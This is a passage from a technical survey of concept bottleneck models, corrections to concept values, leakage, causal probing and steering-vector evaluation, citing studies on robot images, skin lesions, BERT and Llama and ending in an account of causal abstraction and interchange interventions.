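| Right concepts | 84.5 → 92.0% | 84.2 → 89.2% | 86.8 → 90.2% | 87.3 → 91.0% |
| Discovered | 77.6 → 85.7% | 85.8 → 87.6% | 86.1 → 86.1% | 74.0 → 84.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9 → 53.6% | 84.8 → 84.8% | 82.1 → 73.8% | 83.8 → 72.9% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 → 64.1% | 85.3 → 85.2% | 83.0 → 68.7% | 84.5 → 70.5% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 → 68.4% | 83.8 → 83.7% | 84.9 → 71.2% | 85.4 → 72.7% |

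With the right concepts, corrections raised the CBM's accuracy from below the ordinary network's to four points above it. Almost all of the gain came from correcting the knee concept, because knees are so hard to see in these images that the detector does no better than chance on them. Correcting at most one concept per robot already gave 91.8% accuracy.

The labelling rule shows why this one concept matters so much. Take robots with flat feet and three of the five features, whose score is $1.5 - 3\,[\text{knees}] - 2\,[\text{elbows}]$. Their label depends on their knees and elbows, as does that of robots with pointy feet and two of the five features. These borderline robots make up 31% of the total. For a model that knows everything else except elbows, the rule implies the following accuracies:

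| How the model treats knees | Accuracy on borderline robots | Accuracy on all robots |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true value | 78% | 93% |
| Ignores knees | 72% | 91% |
| Guesses, then trusts the guess | 50% | 84% |

The last and first rows are close to the CBM's measured accuracy before and after corrections. Most of its gain therefore came from undoing the harm done by a detector that was no better than chance. A sequentially trained label predictor would probably have learned to ignore knees, because it would have been trained only on that detector's outputs. It would then have started at about 91% and gained little from a correction. A large gain from corrections is not always a sign of a good model.

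The researchers produced nearly the same situation in another way. Developers sometimes restrict the sign of a weight to match expert opinion, so the researchers required the weight on knees to be zero or positive. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. Training accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.0% without the restriction, a difference small enough to pass a routine check. Despite its lower training accuracy, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one before corrections. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which was then the more accurate.

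### True values that lower accuracy

With machine-labelled concepts, corrections reduced the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than chance. The values entered may have been poor. To test this, the researchers repeated the corrections on the same robots and concepts, but entered the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This rounding doesn't switch any concept between present and absent, so any change in accuracy must come from replacing the detector's output.

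The table shows the change in the CBM's accuracy, in percentage points, on robots whose concepts were corrected. Each value is an average over correcting up to one concept, up to three concepts and all concepts.

| Concept set | Own answers entered | Dataset's labels entered |
|---|---|---|
| Right concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
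| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

On the first two sets, the model's own answers make no difference because the standard CBM already passes on rounded values. On the automated sets, they cause most or all of the harm to predictions. The researchers conclude that these models relied on leaked information and that any correction destroys it.

That is probably the main cause, but the check doesn't isolate it. In the label-free CBM, a correction sets a score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, so a score just above the threshold jumps to near the top of its range even when the answer stays "yes". Some of the loss could come from these extreme scores, especially when a correction sets several at once. The check does rule out incorrect concept values as the main cause.

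Replacing the vectors can reduce accuracy even when corrections help overall. With the right concepts, entering the concept embedding model's own answers lowered its accuracy on the corrected robots by 16.4 points, while entering the true values raised it by 18.0. Accuracy was therefore 34.4 points higher with the true values than with the model's own answers, and replacing the vectors cancelled almost half of that benefit.

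Correcting every concept inevitably makes some models less accurate. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given only the true concepts. Once a user has corrected every concept, a CBM with no side-channel predicts from the true concepts alone. If the best predictor given those concepts is 60% accurate and the model was scoring 72%, full correction must lower its accuracy by at least 12 points.

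The researchers found similar losses on two datasets of real images. The first contains images of skin lesions, which clinicians had annotated for seven concepts, and the task is to recognise melanoma. The second contains 25 species from the bird photographs, with the original annotations for each image.

| Dataset and concepts | Before corrections | After one correction | After all corrections |
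|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, clinicians' concepts | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, label-free | 69.7% | 62.4% | 68.8% |
| Birds, human annotations | 39.6% | 43.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 83.6% | 44.5% |

The bird results come from a single training run, but the reversal is very large. Anyone choosing between the two bird models on accuracy alone would pick the label-free one, which predicts much worse once someone corrects all its concepts.

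### Missing concepts and unreliable correctors

The discovered concepts worked less well than the right ones mainly because they didn't cover some foot types, not because of leakage. In the test images, 40% of robots have a foot type that was absent from training. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so correcting them can't indicate whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With the right concepts, the figures were 91% and 93%.

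The other designs can pass on information beyond the listed concepts, so they might have recovered the missing foot shape. None of them beat the ordinary network, and the researchers traced each failure to a different cause.

The concept embedding model encoded the foot shape, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read it with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers trained the probe on familiar foot types, its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% across training runs. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar types, so it could make little use of the information.

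In the probabilistic CBM, a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, the vectors end up almost identical, so correcting the concept to "present" has nearly the same effect as correcting it to "absent", and either correction discards the information from the image.

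This failure is hard to notice when one class is rare, and in a hospital that class could be the patients with the disease. Under a second rule that makes 87.5% of robots Glorps, the probabilistic CBM classified every robot as a Glorp, which gave it 87.5% accuracy. Correcting up to three concepts with true values did not improve that accuracy, but it raised the standard CBM's from 83.9% to 96.6%.

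In the energy-based CBM, the problem was instead that learning an incomplete list of concepts made the image encoding less useful. When the researchers retrained it without the concept objectives, its accuracy before corrections rose by about eight points.

The corrections so far came from the dataset's labels, but real users make mistakes. The researchers simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and also had a language model make corrections from a sharper version of each image. The language model's overall accuracy was also about 80%, but its corrections gave the CBM only 11% of the benefit of perfect ones, compared with 42% for the simulated expert's.

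With the right concepts and at most one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% with the expert's answers and 83.9% with the language model's. Knees again accounted for the difference. The language model was right about them only half the time, no better than the detector, and they needed correcting more often than any other concept. When the researchers swapped only the knee answers, accuracy fell to 84.0% with the expert's answers and rose to 88.5% with the language model's.

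Accuracy fell from 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept to 86.0% when the expert re-entered every concept. Re-entering every concept meant overwriting those the detector had recognised correctly, and the expert got a fifth of these wrong.

Even perfect corrections to a complete list of concepts can fail if the label predictor has learned the wrong rule. The second benchmark shows this with completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid only if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once, so there are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model must reach 99% accuracy on the boards it decides, and may pass uncertain ones to a person who checks individual concepts. The researchers measured the work saved as the share of boards the model decided minus the average share of concepts the person had to check.

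When the handwriting was easy to read, the CBM saved 79.8% of the work with no checks and 81.9% with up to three checks per uncertain board. An ordinary network saved 2.6%. Letting the person check every concept lowered the CBM's saving to 74.5%, although this varied widely between runs. About 42% of the uncertain boards stayed uncertain even with all 27 concepts set to their true values. A board that breaks two constraints is invalid, yet the label predictor gave such boards an average 89% probability of being valid.

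In this task the developer knows the rule and can write it directly into the model. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of the training labels, a CBM with the written rule was unaffected, while one that learned its rule lost about five points of accuracy.

### Correcting a network that has no concept variables

Most networks have no variable named "bone spur" to correct. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), developed a way to enter concept values into an ordinary network. They train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from an activation vector $a$. When a user supplies concept values $c'$, they search for a new vector that is close to the old one and from which the probe reads those values:

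$$a' = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\; \kappa\, L_c\big(q(\tilde a),\, c'\big) + d(a, \tilde a).$$

$L_c$ is the probe's error on the requested concepts, $d$ is the distance from the original vector, and $\kappa$ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the distance. The rest of the network then continues from $a'$. With a linear probe, a single concept and ordinary distance, the edit always moves the original vector along the probe's weight vector $w$, so it is a form of steering with a strength chosen separately for each input.

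Laguna and colleagues define a model's intervenability as the average reduction in label error from such edits:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_y(\hat y, y) - L_y(\hat y', y)\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction before the edit and $\hat y'$ the prediction after it. The definition also works for CBMs, and it is negative if edits make predictions worse. It depends on which concepts users choose to correct, so the same network can have different intervenability in different hospitals.

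The measure can also serve as a training objective. Laguna and colleagues tested a version that freezes the probe and the network up to the edit, then trains the later layers to predict the label from edited activations.

On artificial data where the concepts fully determined the label, edits to the original network improved predictions only slightly. After this fine-tuning, they helped about as much as corrections to a CBM. Some benefit remained with only 50 annotated examples. When the concepts were incomplete, the ordinary network was more accurate than a CBM, and fine-tuning made edits more effective without losing that advantage.

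In a preprint of the same work, Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024) report that chest x-rays were harder, and that editing the original networks did not improve predictions on either of two hospital datasets. After fine-tuning, edits helped, and the networks outperformed CBMs. The researchers also turned each trained network into a CBM by fitting a new label predictor to the probe's output. Correcting concepts in these models either had no effect on predictions or made them worse.

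The edits failed on the original networks even though the probe could read the concepts. On one dataset, it ranked a random x-ray with a given finding above a random one without it 74% of the time, the same as the CBM's detector. The later layers did not respond usefully to changes along the directions the probe had found.

Fine-tuning trains the later layers to respond to an edited activation as intended, which they did not do before. This is a good way to build a tool that a radiologist can correct, but an edit that works after fine-tuning is evidence only about the fine-tuned network, not about how the original network reached its diagnoses.

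### Correct, incorrect and shuffled edits

If a model's predictions don't depend on its concepts, they should neither improve with correct concept values nor worsen with incorrect ones. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested both effects on images of birds, animals and celebrity faces. They compared a standard CBM, a concept embedding model and a CBM trained so that the internal features supporting each concept form a compact group. On the birds, correct values improved the compact-group model's predictions almost as much as the standard CBM's, and more than the concept embedding model's. Its predictions also worsened more than the concept embedding model's when every value was wrong. Results on the other datasets were similar.

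Huang and colleagues argue that predictions in their model depend more on the concepts and less on information that bypasses them. They describe this as responsiveness, not as a causal measurement of leakage. The results call for caution because each curve comes from one training run, and because making every concept wrong can describe a bird that doesn't exist, such as one with several wing colours. A label predictor may do badly on such a combination whatever it has learned about each concept. Responsiveness also makes a model more vulnerable to a user who enters wrong values.

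A better control keeps the edits similar in size and number and changes only which concepts they target. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran such a control on a model that scores both an image and a class name on the same list of concepts and picks the class that matches best. To make a correction, they added a fixed amount to the score of every concept marked as present in the image. In the control, they shuffled the concept labels so that each image received the same number of additions, but to the wrong scores.

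| Dataset | No edit | Matching edits | Shuffled edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 81.7% | 87.1% | 81.1% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 83.2% | 53.5% |

The improvement therefore depends on which scores are increased, and increasing arbitrary scores does not produce it. The average also hides some harm. On the birds, matching edits fixed 61% of the mistakes but made about 10% of the correct predictions wrong. Larger increases made considerably more of them wrong.

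### Better predictions without a causal effect

If true concept values improve predictions and shuffled ones do not, the label predictor must be using the concept, and the true values must contain information about the label that the model lacked. This can happen even when the concept does not cause the label. For example, swelling can help predict arthritis without causing it.

Correcting a concept can improve predictions a lot even when the concept has no causal effect on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster can't see a barometer's needle, guesses whether it is low, and predicts a storm whenever the guess is "low". With storms on 31% of days, the forecaster is right half the time. If a colleague reads out the needle's true position each day, accuracy rises to about 80%, although pushing the needle has no effect on the weather.

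Sometimes the causation runs backwards, from the label to the concept value. In the knee study, radiologists rated most of the findings only for patients who had at some point reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee. Like earlier researchers, Koh and colleagues entered zero for everyone else. A "true" value of zero can therefore mean that nobody rated the finding because the patient's knees were healthy, and correcting the concept to zero then gives the model a hint about the grade.

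The bird concepts have a similar problem. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, which they chose by majority vote over crowdworkers' inconsistent annotations. Correcting "black wings" therefore gives the model information about whether most birds of the true species have black wings, even if this bird is an exception. In Marcinkevičs and colleagues' chest x-rays, the model predicts whether the radiologist's report contains any finding, and most of the concepts are individual findings, so the true concepts nearly determine the answer.

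Shi and colleagues' shuffled control does not remove this problem. They labelled each training image by having an object detector search only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, the matching edits gave the model information about the true class as well as the picture. Shuffling destroys both kinds of information, so the control cannot separate their effects.

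A test of causation would have to change the concept itself and measure the effect on the label. Researchers can't add a bone spur to a patient's knee for such a test, but the robot generator can draw the same robot with and without knees, and its rule gives the correct label probability for both. The published experiments use the generator only for corrections.

For a robot with flat feet, three of the five features and no elbows, adding knees lowers the true probability of being a Glorp from 99.8% to 0.2%. Without a variable for elbows, the best possible label predictor would predict 55% before the change and almost zero after it. That drop is in the right direction but only about half the true size, even though every concept the predictor uses has its true value.

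## Concepts that can be read but not moved cleanly

The robot generator can add knees to a robot without changing the rest of the picture, but nobody has a generator that can do the same inside a language model. A probe may read a concept from the model's activations almost perfectly, yet moving the activations along the probe's direction may change nothing, or may change several concepts at once. The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that a manipulation must meet for its results to count as the effect of a single variable.

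### Woodward's conditions

Woodward defines an intervention $I$ on a variable $X$ only with respect to a particular outcome $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

- $I$ alone sets $X$, so the usual causes of $X$ no longer influence it.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ at their existing values, except those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

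A placebo effect violates the second condition. Suppose a doctor gives some patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because being treated makes them hopeful. Taking the drug is then correlated with faster recovery, even though the doctor decided who took it.

For an edit to a network, $I$ is the edit, $X$ is the concept as the network uses it, and $Y$ is the output. Steering slightly violates the first condition because the original activation stays in the sum. The third condition fails if an operator steers towards refusal only on prompts that already look harmful, because the model would have refused many of them anyway. Running every prompt both with and without the edit solves that problem but doesn't help with the second condition. If the vector for one concept also moves another concept that affects the output, the comparison shows only their combined effect.

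Philosophers call a manipulation fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome along with the intended one. Editing with the "cat" vector is an example, because it also changed colour.

### Setting a total that has parts

Sometimes the variable itself is the problem. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who want to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The risks below come from this invented example, and the shares of people are calculated from its figures.

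| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Somebody who observes a medium total should expect heart disease with probability

$$\frac{0.12 \times 0.1 + 0.32 \times 0.8}{0.44} \approx 0.61.$$

Setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. The risk is 10% if the diet reaches that level with high HDL and low LDL, and 80% if it does so with low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call this manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would measure only the effect of whichever diet the researchers used.

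Setting total cholesterol to medium leaves the amount of LDL unspecified, and that amount matters. This differs from a fat-handed manipulation because LDL is part of the total, so an effect through LDL doesn't bypass it.

This ambiguity does not always matter. In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching a medium total gives a 30% risk. But HDL still causes a different disease, so the effect of setting the total to medium on that disease remains ambiguous. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022), concludes that researchers should ask whether a variable is suitable for studying a particular effect, instead of whether it is a cause in general. Similarly, a steering vector could have a predictable effect on how often a chatbot refuses but an unpredictable effect on how accurate its answers are.

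### From reading a direction to moving along it

A probe's score is also a total, because many different changes to the activations produce the same score. The network also may not use what the probe reads. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, compares this to a pond, which makes no use of a word that someone could decode from its ripples.

Suppose a language model is about to choose between the verbs "lock" and "locks". One activation, $a_1$, is $+1$ if the subject is plural and $-1$ if it is singular. Another, $a_2$, encodes the number of the nearest noun in the same way. The model's preference for the plural verb is $2a_1$, so it depends only on the subject. If the two nouns agree in number in every sentence used to train a probe for the subject's number, the probe may learn the score $0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2$, which would be right for all of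 those sentences.

Now take a sentence in which both nouns are singular and try to make the subject plural.

| Edit to $(a_1, a_2)$ | Result | Probe's score | Preference for plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(-1, -1)$ | $-1$ | $-2$ |
| Add $(0, 4)$ | $(-1, 3)$ | $+1$ | $-2$ |
| Add $(2, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $+1$ | $+2$ |
| Add $(2, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ | $0$ | $+2$ |

Adding $(0, 4)$ changes the probe's prediction but not the verb. Adding $(2, 2)$, which points in the direction of the probe's weights, changes the verb but also makes the nearest noun plural. The last edit is the one the researcher wanted, but the probe's score for it is inconclusive.

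The chest x-ray networks that responded usefully to edits only after fine-tuning may have had the first of these problems.

### Scoring how cleanly an edit works

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure both kinds of failure. They train validation probes, separate from any probe used to design the edit, and apply them to the activations before and after it. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the target concept, and selectivity is how far it leaves other concepts alone:

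$$C = 1 - \delta(P_{\text{after}},\, P_{\text{goal}}), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q_{\text{after}},\, Q_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

$P$ is the validation probe's prediction for the target concept and $Q$ its prediction for another concept. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest distance $Q$ could have moved. Reliability is the harmonic mean,

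$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

Say an edit should make the subject plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is then 0.9. For the nearest noun, the probability of "plural" was 0.8 before the edit and is 0.6 after it, a distance of 0.2. The furthest it could have moved is 0.8, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$, and

$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.75}{0.9 + 0.75} \approx 0.82.$$

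The harmonic mean penalises edits that do well on only one measure. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but if its completeness is zero, so is its reliability. An ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.5.

Canby and colleagues tested six kinds of edit on BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT had to fill in the missing verb in Wikipedia sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the edits were meant to leave the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys") unchanged.

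The edits fall into three groups. AlterRep trains linear classifiers for the concept and pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. Three gradient attacks, borrowed from research on fooling image classifiers, make limited changes until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite value. INLP and RLACE try to erase the concept, so the goal is for the validation probe to find singular and plural equally likely. These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each edit at its most reliable strength:

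| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (the best gradient attack) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep's lead was limited to the last three layers, and the gradient attacks were more reliable in the first nine.

Flaws in the erasure methods may not fully account for their low completeness. INLP uses the same classifiers as AlterRep, so the gap between them can't come from the classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the goal of erasing a concept. An English subject is either singular or plural, so no sentence provides an example of what an activation encoding neither should look like, and the validation probe has none to train on.

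BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time before any edit. At most edit strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb almost every time. The gradient attacks could do as much damage, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where their selectivity was much lower. A large effect on the output can therefore come from either a clean edit or a messy one.

### The same measures on newer models

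*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) reused these measures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, open models newer than BERT but well behind current ones. The paper's own edit, HDMI, needs no probe. It repeatedly changes the activation to raise the model's score for one word, such as "lock", and lower its score for another, such as "locks". HDMI was the most reliable edit in both models on the same kind of Wikipedia sentences.

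| Edit | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep was half as selective in Pythia as in Llama, so a good score in one model is weak evidence about another. The reliability score can also favour an incomplete edit. FGSM scored higher than AlterRep in Pythia, even though the validation probe gave the intended number an average probability of only 44% after FGSM's edit.

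Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a benchmark of short sentences that each test one point of grammar. HDMI led on most of these tasks. But on one task about phrases moved from their usual position, its selectivity in Llama was 0.47, and its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

Some of the perfect selectivity scores on CausalGym provide little information. The edits were supposed to leave the type of preposition near the end of the prompt unchanged. On a gender task with prompts such as "John walked because", every edit in both models had a selectivity of exactly 1. These prompts contain no preposition, so the validation probe probably had only one answer to learn.

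HDMI also raises a problem with Woodward's second condition. In the last layer, the edit adds a multiple of $w_{\text{lock}} - w_{\text{locks}}$, the difference between the weights the model uses to score the two words. This directly favours "lock" whatever the model has computed about the subject, so the changed verb can't show that the model uses the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues evaluate HDMI only with validation probes, not by the text the model then generates.

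Their examples from a version for editing text show that an edit can change more than the user requested. A user asked to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", and the model produced "Today, we were upset and left the room". "They were" would have changed only the number, but "we were" also changed who was upset. In another example, the user asked to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy and his bag. The model made the change and began the next sentence with "She", but left "the boy" as the subject of the first sentence.

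### Whether probes can judge edits made with probes

Researchers need a way to check edits that doesn't depend on the model's output. Probes can serve this purpose, although using them may seem circular when probes also helped design the edits. Judging an edit by the output assumes that the model uses the edited variable, which is the question under study. If a model doesn't use the subject's number, a perfect edit to that number will leave the verb unchanged, and a researcher who looks only at the verb will wrongly conclude that the edit failed.

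As precautions, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on different sentences from those used to design the edits, and chose the sentences so that the two nouns' numbers were independent. In the example with $a_1$ and $a_2$, a probe trained this way would learn to ignore $a_2$ and would correctly validate adding $(2, 0)$. The validation probes were nonlinear, but linear ones ranked the edits in the same order.

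That last check matters because a flexible probe can do well through its own ability. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives the extreme case of a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image network. The language model is technically a probe, but it contributes far more of its own ability to the task than a linear probe does.

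The results do not suggest that validation probes simply give higher scores to editing methods that resemble them. In BERT's last layer, nonlinear validation probes scored AlterRep, which uses linear classifiers, higher than attacks on a nonlinear probe. In the later experiments, they mostly scored HDMI highest, although it uses no probe.

Selectivity covers only the concepts tested, and these experiments tested one per task. An edit could scramble the verb's tense and still score 1. Validation probes are also trained on unedited activations, so their readings are less trustworthy when an edit produces a divergent state, one outside the range that real inputs produce.

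The choice of sentences also did not break the correlation between the subject's number and the number of the verb BERT predicts. BERT picks the right verb form 98.6% of the time, so the two almost always match in its last layer. A validation probe for the subject's number could be detecting the predicted verb's number instead. An edit that changed only the verb's number would then look like a complete edit to the subject's. This may help explain HDMI's high scores, since HDMI directly edits the preference between verbs.

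The measures are therefore better for detecting bad edits than for confirming good ones. Low selectivity shows that an edit disturbed information about another concept, at least as measured by the probe, but high reliability does not show that the edit changed the variable the network uses.

### Steering across different inputs

People usually compute steering vectors from one set of inputs and apply them to others, where they may not work as intended. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) review several failures of this kind in *Position*. They cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which a linear probe was accurate, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. They also cite work that found steering vectors poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, so a steering strength chosen on one set of prompts was wrong for another.

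Moving a concept along a single direction may fail because that direction captures only part of the concept. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts occupy several dimensions, and that probes trained on different datasets may find different directions within them. For example, a vector computed from rude refusals and one computed from apologetic refusals could both separate refusals from answers, but each might work poorly on the other's prompts.

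Average results can hide how much a steering vector's effect varies between prompts. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts without the vector and 60 with it. The vector may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 original refusals into answers. The average is the same in both cases, but a developer who wanted a safer chatbot would accept only the first.

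This variation is easy to measure, since anyone with the model can run each prompt with and without the steering vector. A report on a steering vector should therefore give the vector's average effect and the share of prompts on which it had the opposite effect. That share applies only to the kinds of prompt tested.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes about such results come from using one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. They take three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and illustrate them with refusal.

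| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
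| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

When a steering vector changes whether a model refuses, this is interventional evidence that the vector can control refusal. Joshi and colleagues say that calling it the model's "refusal variable" makes the further claim that the model itself uses that direction to determine whether to refuse. The vector may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut, and other vectors may work equally well. To support the further claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of input without changing unrelated behaviour. Ideally, its effects would also match those of a variable in an explicit causal model.

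Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports. Roughly half of the claims could be read as doing so. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they assigned to levels by their common meaning. They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be a convention of the field, so the result is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

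Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about an activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed and the random seed fixed, so it is too pessimistic to call such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. Claims about a concept are harder to test. To learn whether the model would have refused if it had taken a request to be harmful, a researcher needs an edit that changes only the harmfulness concept, and fat-handed edits change other things too.

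The main opposing view is pragmatic. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by the model's behaviour on those tasks. On this view, a vector that reduces needless refusals is a success whether or not it matches a variable the model uses. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it carries over to the real task, which it may not if the method relied on something particular to the test. They give the example of probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many rarely active parts), where the probes failed when the data changed.

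As a remedy, they favour methods that provably recover the concepts behind the activations, but these have the same kind of limit, because the proofs depend on how the training data vary. One such method learns from pairs of texts in which some concepts differ. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them, just as the researchers in the cholesterol example could not separate HDL from LDL by measuring only the total.

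The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of knowledge. Steering may require finding only the group of dimensions a concept occupies, while changing a single stored fact requires isolating that fact. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals can test a vector on a fresh sample of users' prompts and keep checking it, much as Haavelmo's driver can rely on the pedal curve while the road stays flat and dry. The pragmatic standard is harder to apply when the vector is meant to stop jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, because no test set contains them.

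## Testing whether an edit matches a variable in a causal model

Validation probes show what a classifier can read from a network after an edit. Causal abstraction instead compares the edited network's behavior with that of a simpler causal model when one of the model's variables is set. The comparison requires a hypothesis detailed enough to predict the output after every edit, so researchers have mostly studied small tasks, such as arithmetic and grammar, for which they can write down a complete candidate algorithm.

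### Two routes to the same answer

Take a network that reads three digits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and outputs their total. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

$$S = x_1 + x_2, \qquad Y = S + x_3.$$

This is a structural causal model with one intermediate variable, $S$. Comparing it with the network requires a translation $\tau$, a function that takes the network's activations and returns values for the simpler model's variables. Write $N$ for the network and $M$ for the simpler model. Then $M$ is an abstraction of $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every edit that $\tau$ can translate,

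$$\tau\big(N_{\text{edit}}(x)\big) = M_{\tau(\text{edit})}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

On the left, a researcher edits the network, runs it to the end and translates the result into the simpler model's variables. On the right, the researcher translates first, then performs the corresponding do-operation in the simpler model and runs that to the end. Both procedures must give the same values.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the standard definitions in 2019. In what they call a constructive abstraction, each variable in the simpler model has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the definition with an optional extra group for low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the simpler model. Atticus Geiger and others turned the theory into a practical test for neural networks, most influentially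 in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

### Swapping the sum between two runs

Nobody knows in advance which activations mean "$S$ is 9", so the test copies them from a run in which $S$ is 9. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the simpler model predicts the output. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), with total 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with total 15. In the simpler model, copying $S$ from the source into the base gives $9 + 3 = 12$. The hypothesis passes if copying the activations assigned to $S$ also makes the network answer 12. The network can't pass by repeating its ordinary answer to either input, because neither total is 12.

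This pair is a weak test, however. Each source digit is 3 more than the base digit, so replacing any two digits adds 6 to the total. A network that first adds $x_2$ and $x_3$ would also answer 12 if the researcher copied that sum, because $1 + 11 = 12$. With the source (4, 6, 9), copying $x_1 + x_2$ should give 13, copying $x_2 + x_3$ should give 16, and copying $x_1 + x_3$ should give 15.

Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the simpler model's prediction. The 1,000 possible inputs here give a million pairs. An edit that does nothing would score 6.7%, since the two inputs sometimes have the same $S$, and whole-state patching would score 10%. On a yes-or-no task, doing nothing can score about 50%, so the same IIA can mean very different things on different tasks.

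IIA also tests less than the definition above requires, because it checks only the output, and only for values of $S$ that real inputs produce. It can't distinguish copied activations that hold the sum 9 from ones that hold 4 and 5 separately for a later layer to add.

### Distributed alignment search

The first tests of this kind copied whole neurons, which fails when a network spreads a variable over several of them. Suppose the three-digit network has two activations,

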